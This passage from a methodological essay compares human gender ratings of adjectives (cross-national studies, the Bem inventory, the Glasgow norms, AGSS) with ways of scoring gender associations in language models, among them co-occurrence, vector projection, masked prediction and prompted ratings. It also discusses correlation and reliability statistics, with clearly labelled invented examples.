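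The students worked in 15 languages, and the researchers checked the translations by having them translated back into English. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that single words are harder to translate than sentences, but they point out that the list has many near-synonyms, such as "steady", "stable" and "unexcitable", so one poor translation should do limited damage. They also note that when students in a later study rated how favourable the adjectives were in seven other languages, their ratings correlated between 0.81 and 0.89 with American ones. Near-synonyms limit the error in a summary of the whole stereotype, but they don't correct the score of a mistranslated adjective, and comparisons with language models use the scores of individual adjectives.

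Averaging over countries also makes stereotypes look milder. In Pakistan, 102 adjectives met the cut-off for the male stereotype and 76 met it for the female one. In Japan, 98 and 72 did. When the scores were averaged over all 25 countries, only 79 adjectives met the cut-off for the male stereotype and 56 for the female one. An adjective that scores 80 in one country and 50 in another averages 65 and misses the cut-off, although it is clearly stereotyped in the first country. Pakistan and Japan had the least typical stereotypes of the 25, so other countries may differ less from the average. Still, someone testing a Japanese model would do better to use the Japanese scores.

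### The Bem Sex-Role Inventory

Respondents to the Bem Sex-Role Inventory rate how well 60 characteristics describe them, so their answers measure people rather than words. Twenty of the characteristics are masculine, 20 feminine and 20 neutral. To classify them, Sandra Bem first collected judgements about the characteristics themselves, and these judgements are a kind of gender rating.

For *The Measurement of Psychological Androgyny* (1974), Bem and several students compiled about 200 characteristics that seemed to them positive and either masculine or feminine, along with 200 that seemed neutral. One hundred judges at Stanford University, half of them women, rated the desirability of all 400 on a scale from 1 ("not at all desirable") to 7 ("extremely desirable"). A typical question was "In American society, how desirable is it for a man to be truthful?" Each judge rated the characteristics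 only for a man or only for a woman, so nobody had to compare the sexes directly.

The judges answered in two groups, 40 in the winter of 1972 and 60 the following summer. A characteristic qualified as masculine only if the men and the women in both groups each judged it significantly more desirable for a man, so it had to pass four tests. If the winter judges were evenly divided, only about ten men and ten women rated desirability for each sex, so only large differences could reach significance. The final items did show large differences. Male judges rated the masculine ones 5.59 on average for a man and 2.90 for a woman, and the feminine ones 3.63 for a man and 5.61 for a woman.

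The rule produced reliable categories, but the inventory is a poor human baseline for model scores. The rule sorts words into masculine, feminine and neutral without measuring degree, so "gentle" and "shy" count as equally feminine. Some items aren't adjectives ("acts as a leader", "loves children"). Judges also rated traits by society's standards for how women and men should be, not by their own. A model could fail to match Bem's categories because it has learned what writers say about women and men rather than what Americans in 1972 thought society wanted from them.

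### The Glasgow norms

Psychologists who study reading need to know properties of the words in their experiments, such as how familiar or pleasant they are, so they publish large sets of average ratings called norms. *The Glasgow Norms* (Scott, Keitel and colleagues, 2018) contains ratings of 5,553 English words on nine scales, including gender association. The list covers nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, so only part of it is useful for comparing adjectives.

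On the gender scale, raters scored each word from 1 to 7 for its association with feminine or masculine behaviour, and the word's score is again the average. The raters were 829 native English speakers from the University of Glasgow community. Their average age was about 22, and 72% were women. Rating all 5,553 words on nine scales would have been too much for one person, so each participant received a list of 101 or 150 words and rated the whole list on one scale before moving to the next. Each word received about 33 gender ratings.

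In Glasgow, two words from different lists had mostly different raters, so part of the difference between their scores may come from the raters rather than the words. AGSS avoids this problem because the same 108 people rated every adjective, so a rater who tends to answer "men" shifts all the ratings in the same direction without changing their order. Scott and colleagues reduced the problem in Glasgow by building each list from every eighth or thirty-second word of an alphabetical list. This made the lists similar to each other, but the raters could still differ.

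The screening was finer than in AGSS. Scott and colleagues looked at how long each answer took and found short spells in which some participants clicked quickly, typically repeating the same number. A check on total time would miss most of these spells. They removed every answer given in less than 0.6 seconds, about 3% of the total. Participants could mark a word as unfamiliar instead of guessing, and did so for 0.3% of the answers.

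For 379 words with several meanings, some of the norms' participants saw the word alone and others saw it with a hint, as in "shell (sea)" and "shell (military)". The meanings often received clearly different ratings when the difference between them mattered for the scale. The rating for the word alone did not always match that of its most common meaning. Adjectives need the same care, because a rater who sees only "cold" may think of the weather. Zhu and Liu's annotators made sure that each adjective could describe a person, but a rater may still think of another use.

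Raters in the Glasgow norms tended to rate positive words as more feminine, with a rank correlation of 0.42 between positivity and femininity. The AGSS raters also tended to rate positive adjectives as more feminine than negative ones, although they were different people rating different words in a different language. A model score that partly measures pleasantness would therefore correlate somewhat with either list even if the score contained no information about gender.

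### Choosing an answer format

Asking raters to choose between "men", "women" and "neither" measures how many see a difference, while a numerical scale also measures how large they think the difference is. The two formats can rank adjectives in opposite orders. Suppose ten raters all think one adjective goes slightly more with women, so they all answer 2 on the AGSS scale and the average is 2.0. For another adjective, eight raters answer 1 because they think it describes almost only women, and two answer 5 because they think it describes almost only men, which gives an average of 1.8. Lower scores mean more female, so the second adjective ranks as more female on the scale. If the same raters chose between men and women instead, none would choose men for the first adjective and 20% would for the second, so the first would rank as more female.

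Choices are easy to make and to explain, which helps in a study that spans 25 countries. They work less well for strongly stereotyped words, because an adjective cannot score below 0% men, however feminine people think it is. Scales distinguish more finely between such words, but they rely on raters using the numbers in similar ways, and one person may give a 2 where another with the same opinion gives a 1.

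Both formats treat female and male as opposites. Bem based the inventory on the objection that a person can be both assertive and yielding, depending on the situation. Earlier tests had put masculinity and femininity at opposite ends of one scale, so a respondent who scored higher on one automatically scored lower on the other. Bem scored the two separately. In a sample of 917 students, how masculine they considered themselves was almost unrelated to how feminine they considered themselves, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.11 in the four groups.

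A person can combine masculine and feminine traits, but a word usually names just one trait, so findings about people may not apply to words. Jankowiak, Naranowicz and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotypically thinking*, collected separate femininity and masculinity ratings for 240 Polish and 240 English nouns. In each language, they chose 60 nouns that seemed stereotypically feminine, such as "lullaby", 60 that seemed masculine, such as "hammer", and 120 that seemed neutral, such as "spoon". They left out nouns like "queen" that refer to gender by definition. The raters were 148 native speakers of Polish and 169 of English. One scale ran from 1 (very unfeminine) to 7 (very feminine) and the other from 1 (very unmasculine) to 7 (very masculine), with 4 as the neutral midpoint of each.

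The table shows the average ratings, with a column that adds the two together.

| Nouns | Femininity | Masculinity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, feminine | 5.39 | 2.81 | 8.20 |
| Polish, neutral | 3.91 | 4.07 | 7.98 |
| Polish, masculine | 2.55 | 5.68 | 8.23 |
| English, feminine | 5.42 | 2.79 | 8.21 |
| English, neutral | 4.01 | 4.01 | 8.02 |
| English, masculine | 2.65 | 5.46 | 8.11 |

If the masculinity scale were the femininity scale reversed, the two ratings would always sum to exactly 8. The actual sums are all within about 0.25 of 8. The second scale also added little for most individual nouns, because their femininity and masculinity ratings were negatively correlated. The correlations were −0.85 for the feminine Polish nouns, −0.75 for the masculine ones and −0.51 for the neutral ones, and in English they ranged from −0.87 to −0.91.

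Two features of the study probably made the scales look more redundant than they need to be. The researchers selected nouns that seemed feminine, masculine or neutral, but had no group for nouns that seemed strongly both, so the words for which a second scale would be most useful were unlikely to be included. The low ends of the scales, "very unfeminine" and "very unmasculine", also encourage raters to treat femininity and masculinity as opposites. Someone who finds "hammer" masculine may well rate it as unfeminine too. A scale starting at "not at all feminine" would make it easier to rate a word high or low on both.

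The choice matters most for words near the middle. On the single scale in AGSS, an adjective that people associate strongly with both sexes gets a 3, and so does one they associate with neither. A researcher testing whether a model treats gender as irrelevant to a word would need to tell these apart. One scale is quicker and seems to lose little when the goal is only to place adjectives on a line from female to male.

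### Who does the rating

Women gave more stereotypical ratings than men in both noun studies. On average, Polish women rated the feminine nouns 5.54 for femininity, compared with 5.24 for Polish men, and the masculine nouns 5.83 for masculinity, compared with 5.52. Jankowiak and colleagues suggest that women have internalised the stereotypes more strongly, perhaps because stereotypes affect them more. Women may instead know the stereotypes better without believing them, and the ratings cannot distinguish between these explanations.

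The difference is too small to worry about for most purposes. With a gap of 0.3 points, a sample that is 72% women, like Glasgow's, would have an average only about 0.07 points more extreme than a balanced sample. The gap would matter more when comparing a list rated only by women with one rated only by men.

Ratings also varied with how raters saw themselves. Jankowiak and colleagues had participants fill in a version of the Bem inventory. Polish participants who described themselves as low in both masculine and feminine traits gave the feminine nouns an average femininity of 4.96, while those whose traits matched their own sex gave 5.54. This gap is larger than the one between women and men, so a sample with equal numbers of each sex can still be unbalanced in other ways that affect the ratings.

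The language of the words can also affect their ratings. Every Polish noun has a grammatical gender, and feminine-stereotyped nouns received higher femininity ratings when they were grammatically feminine (5.70) than when they were grammatically masculine (5.09). Grammatical gender made no difference for masculine-stereotyped nouns. Polish and English ratings did not differ significantly overall, so grammatical gender seems to affect the ratings of some words without making the whole language more stereotyped. Chinese adjectives have no grammatical gender, so their ratings are not subject to this effect.

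### How old ratings age

Researchers often use ratings long after they were collected. Bem's judges gave their ratings in 1972, and Jankowiak and colleagues used the resulting categories to classify participants in 2022. The results of the 25-country study first appeared in 1982. If associations have changed since then, a current model's scores may differ from an old list because the scores accurately reflect current usage.

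In *Current gender stereotypes and their evaluative content*, Hosoda and Stone had 173 undergraduates rate 300 attributes for their association with women and men, and another 57 people rate how favourable the attributes were. The content of American gender stereotypes appeared to have stayed the same over the years, while the value people attached to the traits was changing. There were signs of a similar pattern in the 1970s, when ideas about desirable traits may have shifted but stereotypes of the typical woman and man stayed very stable. If this pattern is general, prescriptive ratings like Bem's should go out of date sooner than ratings of what people associate with each sex.

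Students are a narrow group, and national opinion polls suggest a less uniform pattern across traits. Alice Eagly and colleagues analysed US polls from 1946 to 2018 and report that people now see the sexes as similar in competence but not in agency. If so, old endorsement ratings of an adjective like "intelligent" may be less reliable today than those of "assertive".

Recent evidence, such as the large differences in expectations that Eareckson and Heilman found, does not suggest that gender stereotypes are close to disappearing. The age difference in AGSS hints that ratings in China are moving towards neutral, but a single survey cannot show whether younger raters stereotype less because of their generation or because of their age.

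How much outdated ratings matter depends on how the ratings have changed. If every adjective's rating in AGSS moved halfway towards 3, "decorous" would go from 1.59 to about 2.3 and "powerful" from 4.44 to 3.72. The old and new ratings would correlate perfectly, so a model's scores would correlate equally well with both. Only claims about the strength of gender associations would be less reliable. A researcher using the old list might conclude that a model has weaker gender associations than people, when people's associations had weakened too.

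If people's ratings of some adjectives change more than others, old ratings can make a good model look inaccurate. In the earlier example with five adjectives, the invented model scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 with the human ratings. If the rating of "powerful" fell to 3.2 and the others stayed the same, the correlation would rise to 0.90, because people would now rate "vulgar" as more male than "powerful", matching the order of the model's scores. A researcher using the old ratings would count that order as an error.

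Researchers can check fairly cheaply whether old ratings still hold by collecting new ratings for some of the same words. The Glasgow norms share 336 words with an earlier set of gender norms, and Scott and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the two sets of ratings. The order of those words had barely changed, even though the raters were different people. A few words' ratings may still have changed a lot despite the high correlation, so researchers should also look at the words with the largest differences.

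## How a gender score is taken from a language model

Model scores depend on researchers' choices at least as much as human gender ratings do. A researcher can count how often an adjective appears near words for women and men, compare word vectors, look at which pronoun a model predicts, or ask a chat model for a rating. These methods can give different results for the same adjective, sometimes because of how the score is calculated rather than what the model learned about women and men.

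### Counting words that appear together

The simplest score uses only the text that a model might learn from. A program counts how often an adjective appears within a fixed distance, such as ten words, of female words ("she", "woman", "daughter") and of male words ("he", "man", "son"). Raw counts are misleading because most large collections of text mention men more often than women. For example, "he" appears 11.8 million times in the English Wikipedia of April 2021 and "she" 3.5 million times, so most adjectives will appear near "he" more often, whatever they mean.

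Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. It compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance. For an adjective $w$ and a list of male words $M$,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,M)=\log\frac{p(w,M)}{p(w)\,p(M)}$$

where $p(w,M)$ is the probability of finding them together. Subtracting the PMI with the female words $F$ cancels the adjective's own frequency, $p(w)$, and leaves

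$$\text{score}(w)=\log\frac{p(w\mid M)}{p(w\mid F)}$$

The score compares the adjective's share of all the words near male words with its share of all the words near female words. *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2021) puts the female share on top of the fraction, so a positive score means a female lean. A positive score means a male lean if the male share is on top. The table gives invented counts for "gentle".

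| | "gentle" | Other words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near male words | 120 | 599,880 | 600,000 |
| Near female words | 80 | 199,920 | 200,000 |

In an invented example, "gentle" appears more often near male words than near female words, but it makes up 0.02% of all the words near male words and 0.04% of those near female words. Its score is the natural logarithm of 0.02/0.04, or −0.69, which is a female lean. Valentini and colleagues found that "nurse" was 3.73 times as likely near female words as near male ones in Wikipedia.

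This score also has a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{1/n_M+1/n_F}$, where $n_M$ and $n_F$ are the adjective's counts near male and female words. For "gentle" the standard error is 0.14, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.98 to −0.41. With a tenth as much text, the counts would be 12 and 8, and the interval would run from −1.59 to 0.20, so the researcher could no longer tell whether the word leans male or female. Scores from word vectors have no comparably simple standard error.

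The method is unreliable for rare words. Suppose "decorous" appears three times near female words and never near male ones. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so researchers add a small number to the counts. With the totals in the table, adding 0.01 gives a score of −6.8, and adding 1 gives −2.5. Based on only three occurrences, both scores make "decorous" look far more female than "gentle".

The score depends directly on usage, so it most resembles the question of whether people use a word more often to describe women or men. The match is only approximate, because "she married a gentle man" counts as evidence for both sexes although only the man is described as gentle. Hoyle and colleagues' model avoids this by using only adjectives grammatically attached to a gendered noun.

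Writers also tend to mention what is unusual. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) points out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" many times more frequent than "male quarterback". Counting those phrases alone would make "nurse" more male than "quarterback". The problem is probably worst for words like "male", which writers often add to mark an exception. Writers use pronouns whether or not a person is an exception, which may be why "nurse" leaned clearly female when the lists included pronouns.

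### Projecting a word onto a gender direction

Word vectors work better for rare words because they also capture second-order associations, which link words that appear in similar contexts but not necessarily together. If "decorous" shares many contexts with "demure", those contexts can give it a female lean even if it never appears near "she".

Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" to get a gender direction, and measured how far other words lie along it. Jiao and Luo applied the same idea to Chinese adjectives with the order reversed, so that positive scores mean a male lean:

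$$\text{score}(w)=\vec{w}\cdot(\vec{he}-\vec{she})$$

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. For example, if "he" is (0.6, 0.8) and "she" is (−0.6, 0.8), the difference is (1.2, 0), so an adjective's score is 1.2 times the first number in its vector. The table shows three invented adjectives before and after normalising, which means scaling every vector to a length of 1.

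| Adjective | Vector | Length | Score | Score after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brave | (0.84, 2.88) | 3.00 | 1.01 | 0.34 |
| stubborn | (0.28, 0.96) | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| burly | (0.25, 0.60) | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

The vectors for "brave" and "stubborn" point in the same direction, but "brave" scores three times as high because its vector is three times as long. Although the vector for "burly" points furthest towards "he", "burly" has the lowest score until the vectors are normalised. Normalising could therefore change both Pearson's and Spearman's correlations with human ratings.

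Bolukbasi and colleagues normalised their vectors, but Jiao and Luo give the formula without saying whether they did. Anyone repeating their calculation would need to know, because a vector's length tends to increase with the word's frequency. Without normalisation, a high score may partly reflect how common the word is.

One argument against normalising comes from *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019), which analysed skip-gram, a common method for training word vectors. If the vectors reproduced the statistics of the text perfectly, and some further assumptions held, the unnormalised projection would equal the co-occurrence score, $\log\,[p(w\mid he)/p(w\mid she)]$, times a constant. A long vector's high score would then reflect a real difference in usage, which normalising would discard.

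Real vectors reproduce the text imperfectly, and some of the errors are systematic. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the gender association of words in Wikipedia with their association in vectors trained on it. "Nurse" went from −0.19 in the text to −1.05 in the vectors, where negative means female. The average strength of the association rose from 0.25 to 0.45 for 68 words from stereotyped analogies, but barely changed for 200 neutral words (0.125 and 0.119). They attribute the increase to second-order associations. The property that helps with rare words therefore also exaggerates stereotypes, which makes a projection score a poor measure of how gendered a word's usage is in the text.

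The choice of "he" and "she" also matters. Bolukbasi and colleagues preferred them to "man" and "woman" because they are frequent and have fewer other meanings. They asked online workers for words that are stereotypically female or male, then tested how well each pair of gender words sorted the 100 most common suggestions. "She" and "he" sorted 89% of them correctly, "woman" and "man" 83%, and "female" and "male" 75%. They also took ten such pairs and calculated the main direction that the ten differences have in common, to depend less on any one pair. Along that direction, the word "male" falls on the female side, perhaps because of phrases like "male nurse".

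Projection scores depend on all the contexts in which a word appears, including many that don't mention anyone's gender. They seem to measure something between usage (whether writers apply the word to women or men) and meaning association (whether the word itself is feminine or masculine). For example, writers apply "effeminate" to men, which should pull its vector towards "he", but the word may also share contexts with "girlish" and "feminine", which would pull it towards "she".

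### Averaging over lists of words

Another vector score replaces the single pair of pronouns with a list of words for each sex. It comes from the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. The full test compares two groups of words, such as terms for science and for the arts, but it starts from a score for each word:

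$$\text{score}(w)=\underset{m\in M}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(\vec{w},\vec{m})-\underset{f\in F}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(\vec{w},\vec{f})$$

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by both lengths, so the vectors don't need to be normalised first. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If each list contains one word and all the vectors have length 1, this score equals the projection score. For "brave", the cosine is 0.94 with "he" and 0.60 with "she", a difference of 0.34, the same as the projection score.

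With longer lists, the result depends on what else the chosen words have in common with the adjective. The table gives invented cosines for "strict".

| List words | Cosine with male word | Cosine with female word | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| he, she | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| man, woman | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.01 |
| father, mother | 0.34 | 0.42 | −0.08 |
| All six words | 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.01 |

"Strict" leans male with the pronouns and female with the words for parents, perhaps because writers often mention strict mothers. Averaging all six gives a score close to neutral. None of these results is wrong, but reporting only one would be misleading.

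Ethayarajh and colleagues produced such a reversal with real vectors. "Door" was significantly more male than "curtain" when the lists contained only "masculine" and "feminine", and significantly more female when they contained only "man" and "woman". With one word in each group, the test's effect size is always 2 or −2, however small or large the difference between the two scores. This is because the effect size is that difference divided by the scores' standard deviation, and the standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them.

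Those lists were contrived to make a point, but published lists also give different results. van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds* repeated a study by Antoniak and Mimno that had gathered 178 word lists from 18 papers. They found that the published lists of female words varied greatly in how close they were to "unpleasantness". They also found that pairing matters when a gender direction is calculated from differences between pairs. When they shuffled the pairs, so that "she" was no longer paired with "he", "she" and "his" ended up at the same end of the direction. A plain difference of averages avoids this problem because it ignores pairing.

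How much the lists affect agreement with people is less clear. Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, compared several lists and formulas on words for kinds of people, such as "nurse" and "boss". The formula made little difference, and usually the list did too, but gender was an exception. For gender, using words from the survey's own scale, which ran from "Always male" to "Always female", lowered the correlation by about 0.5 on average compared with a list from Bolukbasi and colleagues. This fits the finding that "male" can fall on the female side. Building a model's gender score from the same words that the raters saw therefore seems to be a bad idea.

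### Predicting a hidden pronoun

Cosine similarity works less well for BERT, whose vector for a word changes with the sentence. In *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) ran five association tests on BERT, three of them about gender. None of the five results was significant at the 1% level when they used cosine similarity, but all five were when they used BERT's predictions for hidden words.

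To score "gentle" this way, a researcher puts it in a template, which is a sentence frame such as "___ is gentle", and reads off the probabilities that the model gives to "he" and "she" in the blank. The researcher then hides the adjective as well and reads off the probabilities again. The second pair shows how likely each pronoun is in that frame when the model has no information about the trait, and is called the prior. For each pronoun $g$, the association with adjective $w$ is

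$$a(g,w)=\log\frac{p(g\mid \text{sentence with } w)}{p(g\mid \text{sentence with } w \text{ hidden})}$$

According to *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (2020), a positive value means that the adjective made the gender word more likely. The gender score is $a(he,w)-a(she,w)$. The table shows an invented worked example for "gentle".

| | "he" | "she" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with "gentle" visible | 0.30 | 0.18 |
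| Probability with "gentle" hidden | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Association (log of the ratio) | −0.29 | 0.18 |

In "___ is gentle", "he" is more likely than "she". But compared with the same sentence with the adjective hidden, "gentle" lowers the probability of "he" and raises that of "she". The score is the change for "he" minus the change for "she", which is −0.29 − 0.18, or −0.47. Without the comparison to the sentence with the hidden adjective, nearly every adjective might lean male just because the model predicts "he" more readily at the start of a sentence.

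Dividing by the prior may not centre the scores on zero. Kurita and colleagues scored 234 positive and 292 negative trait adjectives with BERT, and 80% of the positive and 79% of the negative adjectives still leaned male. BERT may really associate most traits with men. Or the prior may be a poor zero point, because the second blank in "___ is ___" could be "dead", "married" or "French" as easily as a trait. If so, a score above zero does not by itself show that an adjective leans male.

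In a single template, the prior for "he" and "she" is the same for every adjective with the same number of blanks, so it shifts all their scores by the same amount. The prior can differ when the model splits a word into pieces. *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* hides each part of a compound separately, so "kindergarten teacher" leaves two blanks where "teacher" would leave one. A rare adjective like "decorous" may also be split into several pieces, and its score is then calculated with a different prior.

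Templates add their own noise, because their other words affect the predictions and they suit some adjectives better than others. Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, used six templates, including "my mother is cautious" and "the woman's cautious personality is valued at her work". The second mentions work, so its scores may partly reflect how the model connects gender, caution and work. In "the lady is known for her empathy", the word "her" would still reveal the gender if only "lady" were hidden, so Shrestha and colleagues hid both words.

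Sentences from the same template can differ greatly in how natural they are. Shrestha and colleagues measured this with pseudo-perplexity. They hid each word in turn and had the model predict it, with worse predictions giving a higher score. For the larger version of BERT, "She is a considerate person" scored 1.8 and "She is a concerned person" scored 13.8. A gender difference in the second sentence may reflect the odd phrasing more than the trait, so they gave the first sentence nearly eight times as much weight in a statistical model that also allows for variation between templates and between trait words.

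Masked-probability scores are computed from a model's predictions about sentences, including sentences nobody has written. In "___ is gentle", the pronoun that fills the blank refers to the person whom the adjective describes. This makes the score closer than a count of nearby words to the AGSS scale, on which raters judge whom an adjective describes.

### Asking a chat model for a rating

A researcher can directly ask a chat model the same question that human raters were asked. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, reused the questions from two sets of word norms, including the Glasgow norms, and added a request to answer only with the number. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, to zero so that others could reproduce the results.

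The simplest score is the number in the reply. The other option is to look at the probability $p(k)$ that the model gives to each point $k$ on the scale and calculate the average:

$$\text{score}(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p(k)$$

The table shows why the two can differ, using invented probabilities on the AGSS scale.

| Adjective | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Reply | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
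| gentle | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 3 | 2.77 |
| stubborn | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 3 | 3.39 |

The reply is 3 for both words, but the averages lean in opposite directions. Averaging also avoids the ties that would be common with 466 adjectives on a five-point scale. Conde and colleagues found that the averages generally matched human ratings better than the replies did. But averaging requires access to the model's probabilities, and if the model gives some probability to words other than the five numbers, the researcher has to rescale the five numbers' probabilities to add up to 1.

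The probabilities behind the average of 2.77 describe one model's uncertainty about its next word, so a probability of 0.25 for "2" does not mean that a quarter of people would answer 2. If later training has made the model more likely to give neutral answers, the averages will cluster around 3, though the adjectives could still rank in the same order.

Unlike other model scores, a prompted rating lets the researcher choose the wording, so the prompt can resemble any of the questions that people answer. A researcher could ask the same model whether "emotional" is used more for women or men, whether most people think women or men are more emotional, and how emotional women and men should be. But asking for the model's own view does not reliably measure endorsement, because the answer may mostly reflect what its developers rewarded.

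### Generic "he"

Some uses of "he" and "man" refer to people in general, as in "a tenant must pay if he is liable" or "man is mortal". Adjectives common in laws, manuals and old philosophy can therefore get male-leaning scores without describing men in particular.

Dividing by the overall frequency of "he" does not solve this, because generic uses of "he" cluster around certain adjectives. Suppose "liable" appears 300 times among 600,000 words near "he" and 60 times among 200,000 words near "she". Its co-occurrence score is log(0.0005/0.0003), or 0.51, a male lean. Now suppose 200 of those 300 appearances are near a generic "he", and that generic uses account for 50,000 of the 600,000 words. Without them, "liable" makes up 100 of 550,000 words near "he", and the score becomes −0.50, a female lean.

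Vectors learned from the same text have the same problem. Masked predictions do too, because correcting for the prior removes only the general preference for "he". The written Chinese word for "he" can also refer to a person of unknown gender, which may affect the scores of Jiao and Luo. Adding names or words like "father" and "mother" to the lists would help, although those words have their own associations.

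### Word frequency

Gender scores from word vectors often depend on how frequent a word is, though they should not. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023), Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues shuffled all the words in Wikipedia at random and trained vectors on the result. Shuffling kept each word's frequency but removed its context, so no adjective had any real association with women or men. The cosine-difference score still gave common words a male lean, which grew with frequency. This happened with both skip-gram and GloVe, another common training method, and GloVe also gave rare words a female lean. Co-occurrence scores had only a slight male lean, about the same at every frequency.

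The frequency of the list words also affects the score. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) deleted random sentences containing "he" until only about 10,000 uses were left, compared with more than 3 million uses of "she". Random deletion does not change which words typically appear near "he", but with GloVe, "war" and "battle" still became more female than "hostess", and "lioness" tended to score as male. Real texts are rarely so unbalanced, so changes this large are a worst case. However, distortions were also large in the shuffling experiment, which used Wikipedia's natural frequencies.

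The lengths of the vectors are part of the explanation. Suppose an adjective has a vector of length 2 and a dot product of 2 with both "he" and "she", so it is neutral by that measure. If the vector for "he" has length 2.5 because the word is more common, and the one for "she" has length 2, the cosines are 2/(2 × 2.5) = 0.40 and 2/(2 × 2) = 0.50. Measured by cosine, the adjective leans female by 0.10. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, a word that is neutral in the text gets a cosine difference of zero only if the two list words are equally frequent. Vector length cannot be the whole explanation, because common words tend to lean male in practice. Training must therefore introduce other effects of frequency.

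Word frequency alone will raise the correlation between model scores and human ratings if people rate the common adjectives in a list as male, and lower it if they rate them as female. Researchers can check for this effect by correlating the model scores with word frequency, or by repeating the calculation on shuffled text to see how much of the pattern remains.

### Words with several senses

List words and adjectives can have more than one sense. "Man" can be an exclamation ("oh man!") or a verb ("man the station"), and neither use concerns men. The static vector for "man" mixes these senses, which is one reason pronouns work better.

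The same mixing can hide an adjective's gender lean. Suppose "cold" scores 0.4 (male) when it describes someone's character and −0.05 (slightly female) when it describes the weather or food. If one use in ten is about character and the combined score is roughly a weighted average, the result is 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.05, or −0.005. The word looks neutral, although raters told to think of people might rate it as clearly male.

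Masked models can use the rest of the sentence to identify the intended sense of an adjective, if the template provides enough context. In "my father is clean", the adjective could refer to hygiene, so Shrestha and colleagues included templates with the word "personality" to make the model more likely to treat the adjective as describing character. For a chat model, the researcher can state the sense in the prompt, much as some participants in the Glasgow norms study saw a hint beside an ambiguous word.

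## How human and model scores are compared

Studies that compare human gender ratings with model scores usually report one correlation for the whole word list. A model that matches people well will tend to have a high correlation, but the correlation also depends on how many people rated each word, which words are on the list, and whether something other than gender affects both the ratings and the scores.

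### What one correlation leaves open

Researchers first have to make sure that the human and model scales run in the same direction, or a correlation of 0.6 will appear as −0.6. *Machine individuality* (2026), which compared language models' ratings of words with 14 published sets of human ratings, had to reverse the models' ratings of how exciting the words were.

To picture how much agreement 0.6 is, take two words at random and ask how often people and the model put them in the same order. If both columns follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, the probability is

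$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

The formula gives 50% for a correlation of 0, 67% for 0.5, 70% for 0.6 and 86% for 0.9. *Semantic projection* (2018) reports both measures for scores computed from word vectors, over 52 combinations of a category of things and a feature. The median correlation with human ratings was 0.47, and the median share of pairs in the same order was 65%, close to the 66% the formula gives. At a correlation of about 0.5, roughly one pair in three is in the wrong order.

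Two model scores can correlate closely with each other and still differ in how well they match human ratings. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (Du, Fang and Nguyen, 2021) compares three gender scores computed from the same vectors. The lowest correlation, 0.836, was between a projection onto a gender direction and a score based on how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours lean male or female. If one of these two scores had a correlation of 0.60 with a human baseline, the other could mathematically have any correlation from 0.06 to 0.94. The ends of that range are unlikely in practice, but researchers can't assume that a result for one score holds for the other.

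### Cronbach's alpha and what it measures in AGSS

The reliability of a gender rating is how far the average would stay the same with a new sample of raters. Zhu and Liu report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.949 for AGSS and describe the questionnaire as highly reliable. Alpha comes from psychological testing, where people answer $k$ items and the researcher adds up their answers:

$$\alpha=\frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

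Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the answers to item $i$ (the square of their standard deviation), and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of people's total scores. If people who give high answers on one item also give high answers on the others, the totals spread out and alpha approaches 1. If the answers to different items are unrelated, alpha is about 0.

A personality test is meant to tell people apart. When the items are adjectives, alpha likewise shows whether respondents differ consistently from one another, for example because some lean towards "men" throughout. Comparing the ratings with a model's scores requires telling the adjectives apart, so each adjective's average needs to be stable. The table shows two invented groups of raters in which one of these properties occurs without the other.

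| | decorous | cute | vulgar | powerful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, rater A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Group 1, rater B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Group 1, rater C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Group 1, average** | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Group 2, rater A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Group 2, rater B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Group 2, rater C | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| **Group 2, average** | 1.33 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |

Alpha is exactly 1 for the first group when the adjectives are the items, although the group's average ratings contain no information about the words. The second group's raters agree on almost everything, but its alpha is 0 by the same calculation. It becomes 0.99, the figure a researcher would want, when the raters are the items and the adjectives are the things to tell apart.

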